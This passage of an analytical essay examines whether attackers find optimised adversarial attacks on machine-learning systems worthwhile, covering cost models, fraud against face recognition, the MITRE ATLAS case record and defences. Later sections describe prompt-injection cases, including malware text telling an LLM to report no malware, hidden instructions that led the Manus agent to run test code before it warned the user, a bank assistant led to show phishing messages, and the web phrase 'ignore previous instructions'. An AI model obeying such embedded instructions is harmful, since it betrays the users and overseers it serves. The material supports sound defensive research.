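If G rises fivefold to $1,000, the adversarial attack is the better choice from about 250 uses. If G stays at $200 but the adversarial attack's fixed cost falls tenfold to $5,000, it is the better choice from about 115. Cheaper development can therefore matter as much as a larger G, and later sections cover how likely each change is.

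Raising the prize, G, adds more to the expected payoff of whichever attack succeeds more often. If both attacks succeeded 10% of the time, raising G would add the same amount to each, and the adversarial attack would still be worth less than the substitute. If the substitute succeeded more often, raising G would widen the gap.

An attacker who strikes only once has to recover the whole fixed cost from that attack. In the example, such an attacker would choose the adversarial attack only if success were worth more than about $245,000.

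The formula assumes that attackers continue after getting caught. This is true of a spammer who loses an account and opens another, but not of someone who goes to prison. If the first arrest ends the campaign and q is 0.1%, the attacker gets 1,000 uses on average. The adversarial attack in the example would then only break even, before counting the loss L.

### How many uses an attacker gets

Whether an attacker can repeat an attack cheaply is therefore very important. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked:

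C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)

Phishing emails and computer viruses scale because they don't require the attacker to get close to each victim. Stickers on road signs scale badly, as does any attack that requires such access, because somebody has to visit every sign even though the attacker designs the pattern only once. The universal perturbations in the third section, which work on pictures they weren't made for, could scale much better.

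However, Herley points out that attacks that reach millions of people alert both defenders and rival criminals. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. In his view, the expensive part of attacking a malware detector is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common traces, not the optimisation. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool.

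If Berlin is right, the attacker has to pay much of the fixed cost again after every block. If the defender blocks each attack in the example after 500 uses, the adversarial attack loses $25,000 and the substitute makes $6,500. Berlin sells the defence and made the bet informally, and nobody has published a test of it.

How often an attack is used can also affect its chance of success. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that a single spam post on Facebook earns very little on average, so spammers have to post often, which the activity checks described in the last section are meant to detect. A spammer could post as rarely as an ordinary user, but the effort would cost more than the posts are worth.

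#### Profit on average

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most internet users come to no harm each year when so many have poor security. They answer that an attacker who targets a huge number of people must profit on average, so finding a few easy victims isn't enough. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. As an invented example, if each name costs $1 to find and one in 10,000 opens an account worth $2,000, the attacker spends $10,000 for every $2,000 gained.

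Picking victims more carefully is difficult too. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. By Herley's calculation, the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else.

This part of the argument is probably weaker for adversarial examples than for guessed passwords. Passwords differ from customer to customer, but cars of the same model and software version presumably all run the same sign detector. An attacker could therefore rent one car, test it, and learn a lot about thousands of others, which are easy to recognise in the street.

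A successful attack also has to make money. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need accomplices to pass the money on in a way that can't be reversed, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. Gilmer and colleagues see the same problem with a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment as soon as an employee compared it with the image of the cheque, so ordinary forgery may be more attractive.

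The fixed cost may hardly matter to very large operations. Herley cites an estimate that one botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its owners $2.7 million. They could easily have afforded a $50,000 attack, but would have had no reason to buy one unless it earned more than their existing methods.

### Knocking over the stop sign

The best-known example of a substitute attack involves a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Making a subtle adversarial pattern takes a lot of effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over is much easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign.

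In the formula, the substitute has a higher p and a much lower F. Unless it is more likely to get the attacker caught, the pattern would not become the better choice however many times it was used or however much G increased. Knocking the sign over also gets around the memory that three of the four commercial cars had, because a car that never sees the sign has nothing to store. The car may still not crash, since its designers have to plan for missing signs, but that planning would also protect it from the pattern.

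The argument also applies when a person checks the result. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a number plate altered to make a traffic camera misread it. A wrong reading may just lead to a human review, so a driver who wants to avoid fines would do better to make the plate unreadable to people too. At an entrance with a guard and face recognition, a good prosthetic disguise could fool both, while glasses with patterned frames might fool only the camera.

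These comparisons rest on argument rather than measurement, and Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches. The stop sign argument is still convincing because the gap in cost and reliability is large enough not to need exact figures. The gap is less obvious for number plates and cheques.

### When the substitute isn't good enough

People will notice a fallen sign and put it back up. Stickers that look like graffiti might stay for months, and an attacker could pass them off as ordinary vandalism. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler attack can be easier to deny. A fallen sign also affects human drivers, which is a drawback for an attacker who only wants to embarrass a maker of self-driving cars.

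Better deniability lowers q. In the invented example, suppose that getting caught costs the attacker $10,000, and that the attacker is caught once in 1,000 uses of the substitute but once in 10,000 uses of the adversarial attack. Average profit per use falls from $15 to $5 for the substitute, but only from $50 to $49 for the adversarial attack. The adversarial attack then becomes the more profitable option after about 1,100 uses instead of 1,400. If the attacker were caught once in 500 uses of the substitute, the substitute would lose an average of $5 per use. Only the adversarial attack could then make a profit, and it would still take more than 1,000 uses to recover its fixed cost.

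Scale is another possible advantage, but mostly for digital attacks. Knocking over 1,000 signs takes about 1,000 times as long as knocking over one, and the same is true of putting stickers on them. An attacker who sends files can use the same tool on 1,000 targets with little extra effort.

The same is true of distance, since an attacker in another country can neither knock over a sign nor put a sticker on it. A remote attacker can't physically reach a content filter or malware detector either, so they have to get something past the software. Even then, they have alternatives to an adversarial attack, such as cropping a picture or using a stolen account. The next section describes how often real attackers choose them.

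So the substitute is most likely to fail when the attacker sends files, repeats the attack many times and would face serious consequences if caught. A single attack on a road sign meets at most the last of these conditions.

### Queries and human time

Researchers often measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries. This can be misleading, as a 2021 contest illustrates. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the organisers' records, contestants received ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They had to alter the pages' code without changing how the pages looked, so that seven machine learning detectors each put the probability of phishing below 0.1. Contestants saw the probabilities but not the models. If contestants tied on the number of successes, the one who had used the fewest queries won.

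Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as the third-place attack, but it took two people 42 days, or up to 84 person-days, while the third-place attack took one person 12 days. If we assume invented prices of $500 per person-day and one cent per query, the winning attack would have saved $2.88 on queries but required up to $42,000 of labour, compared with $6,000 for the third-place attack.

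The true difference in labour was probably smaller, because the days measure elapsed time rather than work, and the winners said they had waited to see how others did. The rules also gave them a reason to spend time on saving queries. They had originally planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries but may take less human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues think the fourth-place team needed little human effort because it had automated its queries. We therefore can't tell from the contest how long an attack with 320 queries has to take, but the results do show that ranking attacks by queries can be badly misleading about the effort they require.

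Queries become expensive when each one might get an account banned. Their cost depends on the price of a new account and how many queries the attacker can make before it is banned, so the same 9,982 queries could be almost free against one system and unaffordable against another.

Expertise can also matter more than optimisation. In the same contest series a year earlier, contestants had to get 50 malware samples past machine learning detectors. The winning defence stopped 77% of the submitted malware, but the winning attackers got all 50 samples past every detector by hiding them inside other programs, a simple and well-known technique.

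### When a defence is worth having

Companies make a similar calculation when they decide whether to defend against attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) compares an ordinary model with a robust one, which is trained to resist attacks. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company that uses one has to accept those extra mistakes even when nobody attacks.

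Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and r the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs k_n and an error caused by an attack costs k_a. (The letters differ slightly from the original, which uses p for the share of attacks.) The expected cost per prediction is:

Ordinary model: k_n(1 − r)(1 − A) + k_a r

Robust model: k_n(1 − r)(1 − A + z) + k_a r(1 − A + z)

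The comparison is generous to the robust model. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. If both kinds of error cost the same, the two models break even when:

z = rA

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 0.95 percentage points lower than the standard model's.

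Robust training can also easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, according to Raff and colleagues. If the loss of accuracy is already greater than rA, no number of predictions will make up for the extra computing.

The result changes a lot when attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. The break-even condition is then:

k_a r(A − z) = k_n(1 − r)z

Training Gmail's file-type model on attacked files lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%. If all errors were equally harmful, this training would be worthwhile only if at least about 2% of files were attacks. If an error caused by an attack did 100 times as much harm as any other error, one attack in about 4,850 files would be enough. Raff and colleagues recognise that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, a bank may recover an ordinary loan made by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has already moved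 abroad.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real image classifiers that fits the equal-cost case. One defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was not the best choice at any attack rate.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, partly because they expect few attacks. They consider white-box attacks impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. But they consider attacks with partial or no knowledge of the model realistic, and recommend robust models for products that attackers can take apart at home, such as antivirus software. In the version published two years later (Raff et al., 2025), they still argue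 that most real-world applications may not immediately need robust models.

Their estimates of how common attacks are are based on judgement, and some of their evidence is dated. They cite a 2021 finding that attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, but the attacks on commercial vision-language models in the third section succeeded much more often.

Another weakness of the model is that it treats r as constant, although r depends on whether attackers expect to profit. A company may see almost no attacks because none has been profitable yet. If the gain rises or a new tool lowers the fixed cost, r could increase quickly, and last year's figure would be a poor guide. A good defence would reduce r, since attackers who can't make a profit will go elsewhere.

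Several of the cheaper measures that Raff and colleagues recommend work this way. Asking for a credit card at sign-up raises both the marginal cost and an attacker's chance of getting caught. Retraining a model every few months can limit how many times an attacker can reuse an attack. They also suggest having people check a random sample of predictions, which would let the company estimate r.

An attack that earns little can still do a lot of damage. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a detector. If the victim restores the files without paying the ransom, the attacker earns nothing, but the victim still has to pay for the recovery. The attacker's incentive therefore helps predict how often attacks happen, but not how much each one costs the victim.

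### Errors that nobody exploits

Some researchers think these errors deserve study even if no attacker ever uses them. Gilmer and colleagues, who did much to question the security argument, agree that errors found by optimisation are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible. They suggest presenting the research as a contribution to machine learning in general. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, adds that basic research on small perturbations may later matter for security. In the exchange with Sophos, the researcher Battista Biggio similarly defended his work by saying that people should know when a model isn't learning what they expect.

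This reply is stronger if fixing the worst errors also fixes ordinary ones. An earlier study by Gilmer and others found that, on one artificial dataset, networks were already almost as robust as their ordinary error rate allowed, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Nobody had shown the same for photographs. The results of actual defences are less encouraging. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that would lead to general solutions, but by 2018 the best solutions seemed to work only against the kind of perturbation they were trained on, and many also made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

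Studying these errors is therefore easier to justify than using every defence against them. If a defence makes a stop sign detector resist faint noise but miss ordinary signs more often, the car may well be less safe.

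## What real attackers have done

Phishers have a constant reason to attack image models. A fake login page has to look enough like the real one to fool a bank's customer without a detector recognising whose page it copies. Apruzzese and colleagues used a security company's logs from July 2022 to study how phishers deal with this problem.

The company's detector combines several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare the appearance of pages and detect login forms. It gives each page a phishing score, blocks or allows most pages automatically and passes the doubtful ones to human analysts. In that month it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, of which 9,174 were doubtful. The researchers limited their search to imitations of the 40 domains that phishers targeted most.

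Two of them went through the uncertain pages, asking whether each could be an adversarial example, and stopped once they had found 100. That took 4,600 pages, so only about 2% qualified. The others had confused the detector because they looked unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The 100 suspicious pages used these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
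| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlaid or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking all make it harder for software to read the company's name in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Image spam exploits a similar weakness by putting its words in a picture, where a filter that only reads text can't read them.

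Under the broad definition in the first section, all 100 pages could count as adversarial examples, since somebody apparently designed them to confuse a detector. But nothing about them suggested that anyone had calculated a gradient. Optimising against this detector would also have been slow, because to learn how it judged a page, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

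### Frauds against face recognition

The largest recorded losses come from attacks on identity checks. MITRE, an American non-profit, includes a fraud against the Shanghai tax office in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Starting in 2018, two people set up a shell company, got past the tax system's face recognition and collected $77 million by sending invoices to supposed clients.

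Raff and colleagues report that the fraudsters stole other people's photographs and turned them into deepfakes that seemed to respond like a live person. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the MITRE record, the fraudsters then used a virtual camera app, which sends other software a prepared video instead of the camera's picture.

This method avoided most of the obstacles to a physical attack, since the fraudsters didn't have to print anything or worry about light and angles. They probably didn't need to make the face recognition model misidentify anyone either, because it received a video of the victim's face and matched it to the victim. The system failed because it accepted the video as live, so the fraudsters got past the matching model without optimising anything against it.

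Criminals can buy what they need for this kind of fraud. In *The Living Dead*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat, Wang (2023) listed black-market prices of $5 for an identity document with a high-quality photograph, $300 for software and video lessons on making animated faces, and $250 for a device with special software. In 2019, two young men defeated a local bank's face recognition and opened 76 fake accounts. At Wang's prices, the lessons, the device and 76 identities would cost $930, or about $12 per identity. An optimised attack on the face recognition model would have to be very cheap to compete with that.

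A fraud in California needed even less technology. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 unemployment claims under stolen identities. The state checked applicants through a company called ID.me, which compared a photograph of their identity document with a selfie. He put photographs of himself in different wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million.

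Here too, the face comparison correctly matched two pictures of the same man, but the document check accepted forged licences. Many of his claims failed, but he still averaged about $19,000 per claim filed. The state and ID.me eventually noticed the fraud, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

### Spam, malware and machines in the street

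Spammers also put much of their effort into getting fake or stolen accounts rather than fooling the content classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most malicious activity on Facebook comes from such accounts. A stolen account helps a spammer with every post, not just with getting one altered picture past a check.

Malware authors have a similar shortcut called packing, which compresses or scrambles a program so that a scanner can't easily read its contents. Raff and colleagues describe packing tools as cheap, widely available and able to get past all modern antivirus systems. That may overstate their power, since a scanner that monitors running programs may still catch packed malware. But a criminal who only needs to hide a file's contents has little reason to calculate which bytes to change.

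MITRE lists two malicious cases that come closer to attacking a model:

- In 2020, someone used a tool that rewrites program code to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware, then uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Some of the variants didn't even run. MITRE classes this as poisoning, which means corrupting the data that models learn from. Nobody has identified the attacker, and there is no recorded loss.
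- In June 2025, the security company Check Point reported a malware prototype called Skynet, which contained a written instruction telling any language model that examined it to report that it had found no malware. This is prompt injection. It didn't work on the models that Check Point tested, and the malware itself was unfinished, as it collected files without sending them anywhere.

Whoever wrote Skynet clearly had AI detectors in mind but seems to have guessed at the wording. Testing it on even a few common models would probably have shown that it failed.

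Attacks on systems that perceive the physical world have been cruder still. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They found this method by trial and error, and it didn't matter to them whether any model had mislabelled the cone. Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and an official at US Central Command said in 2024 that this could confuse weapons that recognise targets from images. It isn't publicly known whether anyone tested the tyres against such a weapon first.

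### Researchers' demonstrations

People have optimised attacks against commercial products, but the documented examples come from researchers. MITRE labels each case in ATLAS as an exercise or an incident. Of 36 cases (the 24 oldest and 12 that it added between December 2025 and March 2026), 24 are exercises and 12 are incidents. All of these cases in which somebody clearly optimised an input against a model were exercises.

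| Target | Year | Attacker | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's email filter | 2019 | Silent Break Security | Built a copy of the model and used it to design emails that the real filter let through |
| Palo Alto Networks' detector of malware traffic | 2020 | The company's own researchers | Built a similar model, then adjusted samples until they evaded it |
| Google Translate and Systran | 2020 | University of California, Berkeley | Copied the service through its public interface, then transferred attacks to the real ones |
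| Kaspersky's malware detector | 2021 | The company's own researchers | Used knowledge of the model's input features, without its parameters |

Another exercise shows that the line between optimisation and ordinary hacking can be blurred. In 2019, the security company Skylight found a string of text that got malware past Cylance's antivirus product when added to the end of a malicious file. Raff and colleagues explain that Cylance kept a list of trusted programs to avoid false alarms, and Skylight's researchers worked out from the product which strings the list relied on. They needed a detailed understanding of the system but no gradient. A string that works on many files is also easy to reuse, so this one would have been valuable to a criminal.

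These exercises are evidence that technical difficulty can't be the only reason for the lack of criminal cases. Several of the attackers had no access to the target's parameters, and some of them succeeded against live products. But company researchers don't have to make a profit from an attack, and they don't risk prison if they are caught. An exercise can also leave out part of the real system. Raff and colleagues note that the Proofpoint attack didn't involve several other parts of the company's email protection.

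#### What counts as a real attack

Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, after excluding cases that relied only on human effort. They asked whether each took place outside a research setting, whether the attacker meant harm, and whether there was an easier way to reach the same goal.

The Shanghai fraud was the only one of the eight that was clearly a crime. Five others were research projects or weaknesses that researchers had disclosed to the company. One was a pattern printed on a hat, meant to stop face recognition from identifying the wearer, though it would probably make people look more closely. Another was a sound that fooled a voice recognition system but seemed to require a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone. The remaining two were a security lapse at a face recognition company and a dispute over whether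 Microsoft had copied Google's search results.

Labels in databases can therefore be misleading. MITRE classes the security lapse at Clearview AI as an incident, although it was researchers who got in. In a fact sheet, MITRE calls the Shanghai fraud an "adversarial attack", which readers could easily take to mean that the fraudsters computed a perturbation. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes an incident in which adversarial examples turned up in a detector's logs. The incident appears to come from the study by Apruzzese and colleagues, but they concluded that the pages were unlikely to have come from gradient calculations.

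Only three of the 12 incidents in the ATLAS sample involved evading a detector or an identity check: the Shanghai fraud, the wigs and the Skynet prototype. Most of the others involved chatbots, malicious software packages or badly secured servers.

ATLAS is growing, but mostly in other areas. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, along with wider coverage of language models and AI agents (programs that act with little supervision). All twelve newer cases in the sample involve language models or tools built around them. This may reflect what attackers are doing, what contributors find interesting, or both.

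One recent addition does concern face recognition. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a scenario in which an attacker replaces a phone's live camera feed, much as the Shanghai fraudsters did. Internal testers at iProov, which sells identity checks, produced the scenario, so it is a demonstration, not evidence of another crime.

### Why the record may be incomplete

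In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. Even if all eight were different and relevant, they would make up 0.5% of the reports. In 2020, the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, model theft or corrupted training data. Nothing in the public record comes close to that. By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still knew of very few cases in which real attackers had used gradients to cause harm through a production system.

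A keyword search can miss relevant cases, however. MITRE's description of the wig fraud contains neither of those search terms, and a journalist writing about it would have no reason to use them. More importantly, an attack enters a database only if somebody notices it, investigates it, works out how it was done and publishes the result. If N is the number of attacks, the expected number of public cases is:

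N × P(noticed) × P(investigated) × P(method identified) × P(published)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. If each were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, one attack in 10,000 would become public, and an empty database would be consistent with several thousand attacks.

All four steps can fail. When a spam filter misses a message, the recipient just deletes it, and a company that finds a weakness in its detector has good reasons not to publicize it. Armies are even less likely to publish attacks that worked on their weapons. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models, so they were presumably not looking for attacks either.

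Most research on adversarial attacks has not dealt with security tools or real systems. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% ran tests on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on real systems.

#### Errors made with confidence

The phishing study has a more specific gap, because it covered only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good attack produces a page that the detector confidently judges harmless, but analysts never saw such pages, so the sample couldn't include them. If a page had scored as low as the phishing contest required, the company's detector would probably have let it through without an analyst's review.

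The sample therefore mostly contains attacks that only partly worked, so it can't establish that none of the pages that got through were optimised. If the 100 pages were a random sample of all evasive pages, and the researchers could reliably recognise an optimised one, finding none would suggest with 95% confidence that optimised pages made up less than about 3% of the total. Neither condition holds, so the true share could be higher.

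This gap also hides successful guesswork. A page with no logo or company name might get a confident pass, and so might one built by an expert in web pages who never calculates a gradient. The contest's winners relied on that kind of expertise. The missing pages could therefore include more optimised attacks than the sample, or just better guesses.

#### Guesses that look like calculations

Even when analysts have the altered input, they may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. A phisher might blur a logo at random, or test many kinds of blur on a surrogate model and keep the one that works best. The two pages could look identical. Apruzzese and colleagues say the only way to be completely certain would be to ask the attacker. Their poster about the study raises the possibility that real attackers compute gradients, which the researchers could not yet prove.

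They still consider their conclusion reasonable, because an attacker who can succeed with an easy trick is unlikely to bother with a harder one. This is plausible, but it relies on the economic argument from the last section, so the phishing pages aren't fully independent evidence for that argument. The pages do show independently that easy tricks are common and still cause trouble for a commercial detector.

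#### Where silence is informative

The lack of recorded cases is better evidence for some crimes than for others. When a fraud costs millions of dollars, somebody usually notices, and the police and courts have a reason to find out how it happened. In both large identity frauds, investigators could describe the method in some detail. If optimised attacks on face recognition had caused many losses of that size, at least a few would probably have come to light.

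The same reasoning is much weaker for spam and malware, where each success is small and a file that gets through may never attract attention. It is also weak for attacks that depend on secrecy, such as espionage. An attacker who evades a malware detector to spy on a company has good reason to keep the method hidden, and the company may never learn of the attack.

Comparing crude and optimised attacks is more informative than counting either kind alone. Most of the obstacles to publication apply to both, yet many crude attacks have come to light and the cases above include no clear example of a malicious, optimised one. Optimised attacks may be harder to notice and recognise, but they would have to be very much harder to stay hidden if they were as common as guesswork. The record is therefore better evidence that attackers mostly use simpler methods than it is for any estimate of how many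 optimised attacks there have been.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Unlike the phishing study, the random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend would include confident errors. If people check n random predictions and find no attacks, the share of attacks r is, with 95% confidence, below about:

r = 3/n

Checking 3,000 predictions and finding nothing would put the share at no more than about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks, more than three times the number of uncertain pages the phishing detector produced in a month. It would take less work to start with pages that the detector had confidently allowed and customers later reported as phishing. This would still miss anything the customers didn't notice, but it would show what successful attackers do, which the phishing study couldn't.

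An audit can find an attack without revealing how the attacker made it, so Apruzzese and colleagues recommend more work on forensic methods that could trace this. One simple test would be to replace a suspicious alteration, such as a blur, with others of the same kind and size. If almost any blur of that strength fools the detector, the attacker needed only a guess. If the original blur works and hundreds of similar ones fail, somebody probably searched for it. The test wouldn't distinguish a gradient calculation from a phisher who tried 500 blurs and kept the best, but it would still be informative, because the phisher's method is a crude query attack.

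Query logs could also help, since a long run of near-identical inputs before the successful one would point to a query attack rather than a lucky guess. But the company would have to keep the logs and link accounts belonging to the same person. Even then, a transfer attack would not leave this pattern in the logs.

Evidence from criminals doesn't depend on the victim noticing an attack. Police sometimes seize a suspect's computer, and a surrogate model or a program for computing perturbations would be hard to explain innocently. Black markets are also useful, since sellers advertise what customers will pay for. The goods on Wang's list were stolen documents, animated faces and modified phones. Three products from one talk are a very small sample, but if sellers began offering perturbations that worked against a named bank's face recognition, that would be strong evidence that criminals had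 found a use for them, even if no bank had reported a loss.

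## Whether attackers will gain more

Attackers have mostly done well with crude methods, but their reasons for targeting models may be getting stronger. The argument that attacks on deployed systems will grow has four premises:

1. People and companies will leave more valuable decisions to machine learning, with less human checking.
2. Attackers can turn the resulting errors into money, or into something else they want.
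3. Substitute attacks will not absorb the extra effort that higher rewards attract.
4. The practical obstacles give way to effort.

The next section covers the premise about obstacles. The other three premises concern incentives, and the argument needs all of them to hold for the same system. Self-driving cars could take over most driving, for example, without giving thieves any reason to tamper with road signs. Many attackers could also start targeting models and still have no use for optimised perturbations, because a plain sentence works well enough. The evidence on prompt injection suggests something like this is happening.

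### What people hand over to models

AI agents are the clearest sign that people are delegating more. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 33% to their web browser and 31% to messaging apps. Fewer had given access to health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%).

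People were most careful with the accounts that a thief would most like to reach. This may protect them less than they expect, because a thief who can read their email could reset their passwords on many services. But an agent connected to a bank account may still have to ask its owner before it pays anyone.

It is harder to tell whether human checking is declining. A rough measure of what an attacker could hope to influence is:

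exposure = N × v × u

Exposure is the number of decisions that models make, multiplied by their average value and by the share that take effect before a person checks them. If the number of decisions stays the same, doubling their average value and halving that share leaves exposure unchanged. Adoption surveys provide much more information about the number of decisions than about the share that take effect before a check.

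A check also has to happen before the agent acts. Researchers at the company Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to a user of Manus, an agent that can read Gmail. Manus detected the malicious instructions and warned the user. When the researchers disguised the instructions, Manus ran their harmless test code before warning the user. If the instructions had been to send a payment, the warning would have come too late to prevent it. The flaw no longer exists.

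Companies and governments delegated some tasks to automated systems years ago. The attackers described in the last section used prepared video and wigs against automated identity checks in Shanghai and California, and traffic cones against driverless taxis in San Francisco. Automating valuable decisions with little human checking therefore doesn't seem to be enough on its own to lead to optimised attacks.

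Attackers' behaviour is some evidence of which decisions companies have delegated to AI. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advert with hidden text addressed to an AI system that reviews adverts. Whoever wrote the text evidently expected a model, not a person, to decide whether the advert could run.

### Turning an error into money

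The same error rate can be worth a fortune to an attacker in one system and nothing in another.

| Target | What a success brings | How the attacker profits |
|---|---|---|
| Road sign detector | A car misses a sign or obeys a fake one | No direct way |
| Identity check | An account, loan or benefit in a false name | The institution pays the attacker |
| Advertising review | A scam advert reaches the public | Some viewers buy |
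| AI recommendations | A business or fake site appears in answers | More customers or more victims |
| Agent with payment access | The agent sends money | Immediately |

An attacker could try to profit indirectly from adversarial road signs, perhaps by extorting a robotaxi company, and a saboteur may not care about money at all. But both could threaten or cause the same harm by removing signs, so having more self-driving cars on the road mostly makes removing signs more attractive.

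Errors in identity checks, by contrast, have already made money for criminals. The man with the wigs averaged about $19,000 per claim filed, and the Shanghai fraud brought in $77 million. It is still unclear whether criminals will ever need to fool the face recognition model itself.

An attacker's gain from fooling an AI agent depends on what the owner lets the agent do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, who calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk" but an agent that can send emails, run commands or process payments a "high-impact target". Defenders therefore have unusual control over the attacker's incentive. A $10 spending limit caps the gain from a single payment at $10, however easily the attacker can fool the model. For most applications,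 Raff and colleagues prefer measures like this, which don't change the model, to robust training.

Thieves may also no longer need accomplices to move stolen money if agents can make payments. A cryptocurrency payment is normally irreversible, so an agent that can make one could send the money straight to the thief.

An AI agent that can't make payments can still help an attacker reach people who can. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A tester sent a customer €0.02 with hidden instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then present a phishing message inside the bank's own app.

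At that price, reaching 10,000 customers would cost €200 in transfers. An attacker would also need their account details, and the bank might notice 10,000 similar payments. Some of the customers would also have to fall for the message. But people who have learned to distrust strange emails may well trust their bank's app, which gives the attacker an advantage over ordinary phishing. Blue41, which ran the test, sells security for AI agents. No criminal is known to have carried out this attack.

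A single bad recommendation can cost a user millions of dollars. According to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026), a user asked ChatGPT in June where to exchange a cryptocurrency token and received a link to a fake site. He approved unlimited withdrawals, and the site's operators took about $2.1 million. An investigator estimated that the scheme took just over $2.2 million in total, so nearly all of it seems to have come from this one victim.

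Nobody has shown that prompt injection caused the bad link. The fake site may have ranked well in a search. Exame also describes scammers who register web addresses similar to that of the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap and buy search adverts to attract victims. The case shows that a place in an assistant's answers could be valuable to criminals, but also that they have other ways to reach the same people.

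### Prompt injection on the public web

Prompt injection is a good test of the argument because almost anyone can attempt it, and researchers can search for the attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, archived in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers also ran targeted searches of two indexes of internet-connected servers, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses. This left 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

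| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some instances had several aims. (A host is roughly a website or server.)

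Most of these injections don't appear to be criminal. In the web archive, 80.6% came from the sites' own operators, many of whom were trying to keep AI crawlers from copying their pages. The most common wording was a request for random numbers. Only 13 instances were attempts to steal data, and some of those were requests only for the system's own instructions.

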